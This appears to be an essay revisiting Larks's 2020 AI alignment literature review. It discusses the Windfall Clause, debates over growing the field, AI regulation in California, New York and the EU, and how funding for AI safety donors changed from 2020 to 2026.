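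By 2023, Larks thought the clause might make AI more dangerous. In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023), Larks argued that a company's managers would in practice choose where the money went. A chief executive who owns 10% of a company would normally receive 10% of its profits. If the clause took half the profits, they would receive 5% and also direct the 50% set aside for charity. Many chief executives have political causes, so they might prefer this arrangement and race harder to develop AI.

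A reader objected that the original proposal would put the money in a trust outside the company's control. Larks replied that no company seemed to have set up a binding trust of this kind, and that managers would have a lot of influence over one. Larks suggested that companies could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on who would benefit, such as everyone in the world equally.

Larks objected to campaigning and to causes Larks thought mistaken, but did not criticize any group's party allegiance in the review. Larks reported without criticism that FHI, CSER and GCRI did political or policy outreach, and called it worthwhile, though a lot to ask, to urge the UK Parliament to make a new research agency focus on existential risks. But the views on privacy, bias and regulation are Larks's own political judgements, and a donor who thinks GDPR did more good than harm has less reason to rate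 the same work lower.

### Would a larger field do better research?

Alex Flint, who also writes about alignment, agreed in *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* that broad outreach on AI policy was probably harmful at that point, because it might set up a conflict with AI researchers. Flint also took Larks to be saying that direct engagement with policymakers helps, but Larks didn't quite say that. Larks called direct attempts to get governments to regulate AI research "very adversarial".

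Flint thought Larks was "completely wrong" about the flywheel. Flint most wanted donors to fund "depth", meaning technical work that improves our understanding of how to build beneficial AI. Flint argued that growth makes such work harder by default, as it does in a company or a large codebase. Important work remains possible, but most people find it hard to ignore the mess building up around them. Flint accepted that the field had to grow, but wanted it to grow gradually, as a by-product of deep work.

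Larks's own complaint about weak papers supports Flint here, since the flywheel relies on prestige to bring people in.

Flint also doubted that anyone could quickly tell which papers had depth, and found it extremely hard even years later to say which research from 2012 or 2018 had advanced the field. Flint praised Larks for judging quality instead of counting papers, but this difficulty affects any review that judges work within a year of publication. It also affects funding, and Flint was distressed that after 20 years the field had no plan for turning large sums of money into a solution.

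Flint advised researchers to start on whatever seems to be the core of the problem, even with a poor understanding of it, and to change direction as they learn more. Flint agreed with Larks that strategy essays are rarely enlightening, though some early ones by Bostrom and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been very useful. Another reader disagreed, saying that strategy research can give an overview that is hard to get from inside the work.

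Linda Linsefors, who founded AI Safety Camp, replied to Flint that the effect of growth depends on who joins. She said people who already care about the risk, often students from effective altruism, are trying to enter the field anyway. If experienced researchers ignore them, they will produce more noise than they would with help, because of the pressure to build academic prestige. She also thought telling them to stay away would be bad for the field's culture.

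Linsefors worried more about AI researchers who join the field because it seems interesting and then divert it from its purpose. The field can't easily keep them out, because it needs respectability, which attracts them. Linsefors's best plan was to get as many committed people as possible into the field.

Linsefors also thought the comparison with a company exaggerated the problem of noise. Someone at MIRI had told Linsefors that he basically didn't read other people's work. Linsefors argued that the constant pressure to publish in universities does more than noise to prevent deep work.

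Flint replied that anyone who wants to contribute should get help, whatever their skill or experience. Flint objected to attracting people with incentives such as prestige, because these bring in people who aren't very interested in the problem and tempt those already doing good work to chase status. Linsefors mostly agreed but pointed out that some people with good motives may be too agreeable to join until the field becomes acceptable.

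### Later laws and campaigns

Events in the United States support Larks's premise that regulation makes researchers hostile, but weaken the premise that useful policy needs their consensus. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson backed it in *In Support of SB 1047* (2024), while *a victory for innovation and open source* (2024), published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, credited the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li with helping to defeat it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill partly because it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how risky their uses were (Larks, *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, 2024). But in 2025 California passed a lighter law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers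 to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). It is too early to tell how useful these laws will be.

The 2026 midterm elections bear on the premise that officials and experts make technical policy, and on Larks's conclusion about the public. Before the vote, Shakeel Hashim, in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* (2026), pointed readers of the news site Transformer to a profile of Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate with an unusually detailed AI agenda who thought voters cared about existential risks from AI. But elections can also hinder legislation. Hashim reported that House Democrats had signalled they would strongly oppose a federal AI bill because they didn't want to give Republicans a win before the midterms. MIRI, meanwhile, had turned to the public, and Soares and Yudkowsky wrote a popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone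 Dies* (2025). MIRI's governance team (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed an agreement led by the United States and China to restrict large-scale AI training and dangerous research. MIRI's change of approach points to a risk missing from Larks's argument, that powerful AI could arrive before researchers agree, though it doesn't prove that outreach works.

### What Larks has said about policy since

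Larks repeated the policy argument in the 2021 edition and was skeptical of the EU's proposed AI Act. Larks pointed out that the draft regulated particular uses of AI rather than the power of the system, and exempted AGI outside high-risk uses, and doubted that the EU would fix such faults once the law was in place.

Legislators added rules for general-purpose models before passing the Act in 2024. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed provisions giving the European Commission the same access to these models, including their parameters, as a developer's own employees have, because ordinary outside testing can miss serious risks. FLI campaigns for regulation, but this is still some evidence that a law can become more useful before researchers reach a consensus.

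Larks has also become more interested in designing policy. In *Concerns with the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, Larks and Myers (2022) criticised a UK bill that would have given public bodies new duties towards future generations, but also wrote that effective altruists should work more on improving policy.

In January 2025, Larks posted *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a plan for a regulator that would control how quickly companies train larger models. On 1 January, the regulator would raise the limit on the size of training runs. It would test all models submitted by 30 June together and approve the safe ones for sale on 31 December, so companies would gain nothing by finishing early. If none passed, the regulator would delay the next increase. Companies would need no oversight to train models of the size used two or three generations earlier.

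The plan starts from the view that rushing to build superintelligent AI would be catastrophic by default. Larks remained sceptical of regulators, trusting them to limit computing power and run tests designed in advance, but not to recognise an important new algorithm. Larks suggested that readers with "less libertarian priors" might want to give regulators more to do.

One reader thought the hardest part would be finding the political will. Larks agreed, but said people often didn't know what to push for, and wanted to offer them something that would harm anyone's interests less than a total pause. This clearly departs from the 2020 argument that pushing for regulation would probably backfire, although Larks didn't say whether campaigners should take the plan to the public.

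## Where did it think a small donor's money still counted, and where did its author give?

Larks concluded that growth in AI safety's funding and number of researchers had made it harder for individual donors to make a difference. With more money in the field, large funders pay for the obvious good projects, and the remaining ones are less promising or harder to find. Because there are more researchers, donors also have more work to read before they find good projects that still need money. Larks also thought that FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI were doing a growing share of the best research, and that extra money would change little at any of them.

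### The money available in 2020

Larks estimated that Open Philanthropy gave about $19 million to AI work in 2020. Two smaller funds also mattered:

- The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pools individual donations and grants them, largely to people and small projects working on long-term risks. It gave about $1.5 million in all, around two thirds of it for AI.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives away money that comes mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It gave about $1.8 million in its first round of the year, including about $1.2 million for AI. Larks expected the second round to be at least as large.

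These figures add up to about $21 million for AI, about 90% of it from Open Philanthropy. A $10,000 donation would have increased the total by about 0.05%.

The yearly totals did not rise steadily. Open Philanthropy listed only four AI grants for 2019, but one of them, to CSET, was for $55 million, almost three times Larks's estimate for all of 2020. In the 2021 edition, Larks put the year's total at about $68.5 million, of which $47 million again went to CSET and $12 million to CHAI. One or two grant decisions could therefore change the total more than all the small donors together.

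Open Philanthropy's list of recommended gifts for small donors included nothing on AI or existential risk, so it gave them little help in finding what it had missed. Larks also questioned how much safety research its AI Fellowship was producing. The fellowship funds doctoral students who want to work on the long-term effects of AI, but over half of the 2018 group seemed to have published nothing relevant to safety in 2019 or 2020. Open Philanthropy told Larks that the fellowship was partly meant to build a community.

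### The LTFF's "tax" and its anonymous grant

Donors who don't want to compare groups can give to a fund and let its managers choose, though Larks joked that they then have to evaluate the managers. The LTFF appealed mainly because it could find small projects that individual donors would never hear about. Larks was most enthusiastic about its grants for individual research, events and online platforms, and more sceptical of paying people to study.

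Larks was disappointed that over a third of the fund's money went to major organisations. Donors can judge and fund such organisations themselves, so Larks called these grants a mild "tax" on people who gave to the fund for its small projects. The managers had said in September that they would keep focusing on small projects and individuals, but their grants to large organisations seemed to have increased since 2019.

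The tax applies only when the fund chooses an organisation the donor would not have chosen. For example, the LTFF gave MIRI $100,000, or about 7% of the year's grants. If the fund made the same choices again, about $67 of every $1,000 from Larks would go to MIRI, which Larks had decided not to support.

Larks accepted that the managers made these grants because they believed they were a good use of the money. One reader said they wouldn't feel taxed as long as a meaningful share of the money went to projects they wouldn't otherwise have heard of. One manager, Oliver Habryka, planned to step back from some of the fund's work because he thought the remaining opportunities had become less valuable. This supports Larks's broader claim that the field was crowded.

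The LTFF also gave about 3% of its money to an unnamed doctoral student. Larks was fairly confident that this was a decent grant, since the fund had described the grant's purpose, reported no conflicts of interest and consulted an extra outside reviewer. Larks understood why someone might want privacy, but worried that donors can't check a fund's judgement if they don't know whom it is paying, and that the problem would be worse if a later anonymous grant came with fewer details.

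### Open Philanthropy's limit on its share

In at least some cases, Open Philanthropy paid no more than 50% or 60% of what a group needed. Some charities argued that this effectively matched outside donations one for one.

Whether outside donations bring in more money from Open Philanthropy depends on what it would do if those donations fell short. Suppose a group needs $1 million and outside donors give $300,000. If Open Philanthropy matches only that $300,000, each outside dollar brings in another. If it gives $500,000 regardless, the outside dollars bring in nothing extra.

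Larks thought the policy was bad because it made charities spend money on fundraising, and other donors spend time on research, to fill a gap that Open Philanthropy could have filled itself. If nobody filled the gap, a valuable project went without the money. Larks also considered matching offers tied to a single charity somewhat dishonest, despite having funded at least one, but encouraged readers to use schemes that match gifts to any charity, such as those many employers run.

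The limit has an advantage that Larks did not discuss. A group with several funders is more likely to survive losing one, and it has to convince more people that its work is worthwhile. Larks valued that kind of pressure when discussing reserves.

### Did the groups need money?

By one reader's count, only four of 17 organisations were publicly asking for donations: GCRI, CLR, AI Impacts and BERI. The reader concluded that AI safety was not very short of money and recommended BERI. A direct gift to a university centre might replace money that the university or another donor would have given, or come with limits on how the centre could spend it. The reader thought giving through BERI would avoid both problems.

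Staff from three organisations replied. The head of EA Funds, which runs the LTFF, said the LTFF was also looking for money, and the reader agreed. An employee of CSER praised BERI but pointed out that FHI, CHAI and CSER were always open to donations. Someone from FLI said FLI was quite short of money, especially for policy research with a technical side. Congress had just told NIST, the US standards agency, to develop a framework for assessing AI risks, and FLI wanted to connect researchers with that work. The same person said it was wrong and potentially dangerous to believe AI safety had enough money.

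All three had an interest in the answer. CSER's reply is weak evidence that small donations still counted, because a group can welcome a gift that doesn't change what it does. FLI's reply is stronger evidence because FLI named work that needed more money.

The reader also left out AI Safety Camp, whose volunteers were considering going professional if they received enough donations. The camp already had just over half of its planned 2021 budget, so a single donor could have closed the gap with about $24,000, even if the field as a whole had plenty of money.

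### Where Larks gave

Larks hid the decision in rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so "CHAI" becomes "PUNV". The decoded passage names three groups that Larks expected to support but gives no amounts.

Larks planned a significant donation to CHAI. Larks thought it had the most credible case for benefiting from more money among the places doing "first-class technical research", but worried that Rohin Shah, a very strong contributor, was leaving for DeepMind and that academic centres can become distracted from their purpose.

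Larks would also probably give to BERI. Universities have prestige and links to mainstream science, and BERI could strengthen their research while keeping it focused on existential risk, which direct grants to universities might not do. Larks's one concern was that BERI was almost a one-man operation. Larks had known its founder, Andrew Critch, well but knew very little about its new head, Sawyer Bernath.

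The third choice was the LTFF, because Larks knew of no other practical way for small donors to fund small projects. Larks was a little worried that the fund's managers might change when it separated from the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that then ran it.

Larks gave MIRI nothing, despite thinking that it had good people and a good record, and that the little it published was strong. Larks could not support a large organisation that went many years without showing tangible results. Larks had been harsh about CSER but now found it much more productive and focused. Larks did not give to it directly, but noted that money for BERI would help CSER indirectly.

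The choice of CHAI is the least consistent with the rest of the review. CHAI's 1.8 years of runway exceeded Larks's limit of about 18 months. Its online donation page was also broken, so anyone paying by credit card had to telephone the university. Larks mildly preferred projects outside the San Francisco Bay Area, reasoning that many funders favour groups near them, but CHAI is in Berkeley.

Of the four groups in the reader's count, Larks chose only BERI. Larks objected to CLR's ethics, which explains its omission, but did not mention GCRI, AI Impacts or AI Safety Camp in the decision.

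### How the choices changed from 2019 to 2021

| Group | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF | Gift | Gift | Gift |
| CHAI | Gift | Significant gift | None |
| BERI | None | Probable gift | None, but probable second choice |
| GCRI | Gift | None | None |
| Ought | Gift | None | None |

In 2019, Larks stopped giving to MIRI after many years of donations, because MIRI disclosed too little and already had a large budget. Larks chose CHAI and Ought because there were few other ways to fund technical safety research. CHAI had large reserves even then, which Larks admitted made a gift less urgent. GCRI had published less than Larks expected, but Larks gave it the benefit of the doubt and wanted to see more the following year. The LTFF was a new choice, made for the same reason as in 2020.

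By 2021, Larks thought that many of the best research groups were either companies or already well funded, and that others disclosed too little to be evaluated. Larks gave only to the LTFF, hoping it would have enough money for skilled people to make a career out of its grants. Larks had also built up many conflicts of interest, some confidential, and asked readers not to treat the choice as a recommendation.

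### How the 2020 choices turned out

The case for CHAI weakened within a year. Open Philanthropy's $12 million grant was over five times CHAI's planned budget for 2021. CHAI then spent only $1.25 million, largely because of the pandemic, and ended the year with about $11 million in cash and pledges, or around six years of runway. Larks may not have known the grant was coming, but the gift probably changed little because CHAI already had enough for 2021 and the field's largest funder clearly liked its work.

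BERI remained a better place for a small gift. It spent $2.3 million in 2021, had about $2.4 million left and was still asking the public for money. It was supporting five main partner groups and ten on trial, up from three and six the year before. Donors could restrict a gift to one partner, but Larks guessed that this made almost no difference for small amounts, because BERI could move its other money to compensate.

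The LTFF grew quickly, granting about $4.96 million in 2021, and Larks would have made 85% of those grants by value. But Larks was "quite concerned" about how little the fund told donors. In December, its website still listed April's grants as the latest and omitted two later rounds, about 55 grants worth $3.5 million. It also did not mention several temporary managers. The fund had begun to let people apply anonymously too, extending a practice that had worried Larks in 2020.

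Larks still gave to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), partly because its managers had privately shared enough information. Other donors could not rely on that information, and using it was somewhat at odds with Larks's preference for public evidence. But Larks had also asked each group which other organisation it would most like to see funded, and the LTFF was the clear favourite. Some of the groups may have hoped for grants from it, though Larks thought any one group's expected share was too small to explain the result.

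Grantmakers also supported these two choices. SFF gave the LTFF $2.1 million in 2021, and the LTFF gave BERI $250,000.

The groups that Larks passed over did not obviously suffer for it. MIRI received large cryptocurrency donations and had about $30 million by the end of 2021. It has since shifted its focus to communicating with the public, so a donation today supports quite different work. FHI, one of the three centres that BERI had mainly supported, also had money, but by late 2021 Oxford had banned it from fundraising, and it closed in 2024.

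### Funding in 2025 and 2026

Funding for AI safety has grown greatly. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017. Manifund, a platform for funding projects, lists about $570 million given by the main funders in 2025, although this counts some money twice because funders give to one another. The table compares Manifund's figures with Larks's estimates for 2020.

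| Funder | 2020 | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | $19 million | $409 million | $1 billion |
| SFF | $1.8 million (first round only) | $35 million | $64 million |
| LTFF, then its successor | $1.5 million | $1.2 million | $4 million |

Coefficient Giving's total is probably higher, since the 2025 figure covers only public grants, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. A single research group can now raise more than the three funders gave to AI in 2020. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a non-profit, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025. But the LTFF gave about as much in 2025 as in 2020.

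The LTFF is now closing. In *Closing the LTFF*, one of its managers wrote that few others were making grants in AI safety when it began in 2017, but that several large programmes now do. The managers also thought their other work was more valuable. Some of the grants they liked best, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, were legally complicated for CEA. They did not pass the name to a new team because the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, which Larks had also worried about in 2020.

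The managers will oversee the distribution of up to three quarters of the remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new joint grant-making scheme that Habryka started. The rest will help start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds, which runs the new fund, reported that the LTFF had made over 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. The average grant was about $43,000.

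The new fund's plans address both of Larks's complaints about the old one. It expects most grants to be below $150,000 and will focus on early-stage projects rather than established organisations that large funders already support. It will report regularly on its grants, quarterly at first. The reports will include private grants in the totals without naming the recipients, so donors will still be unable to check those grants individually.

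EA Funds argues that small grants matter even more when a field is well funded. It expects new AI fortunes to bring in far more money than existing organisations can use, and says that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens. It says new organisations need to start before the larger donors arrive because they take time to build. This is plausible, though EA Funds is also trying to raise money. Its starting grant was only about $1 million, and it thinks it could usefully spend several times as much.

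Small donors also have more choice than in 2020, when Larks knew of only one practical way to fund small projects. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* invites anyone to contribute to a pooled fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, and Manifund lists Lightcone Commons and several other funders as accepting donations. To show donors what it would do with more money, the Long-Term Future Fund published disguised versions of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected, including a six-month stipend for independent safety research. It told them that extra money would pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality.
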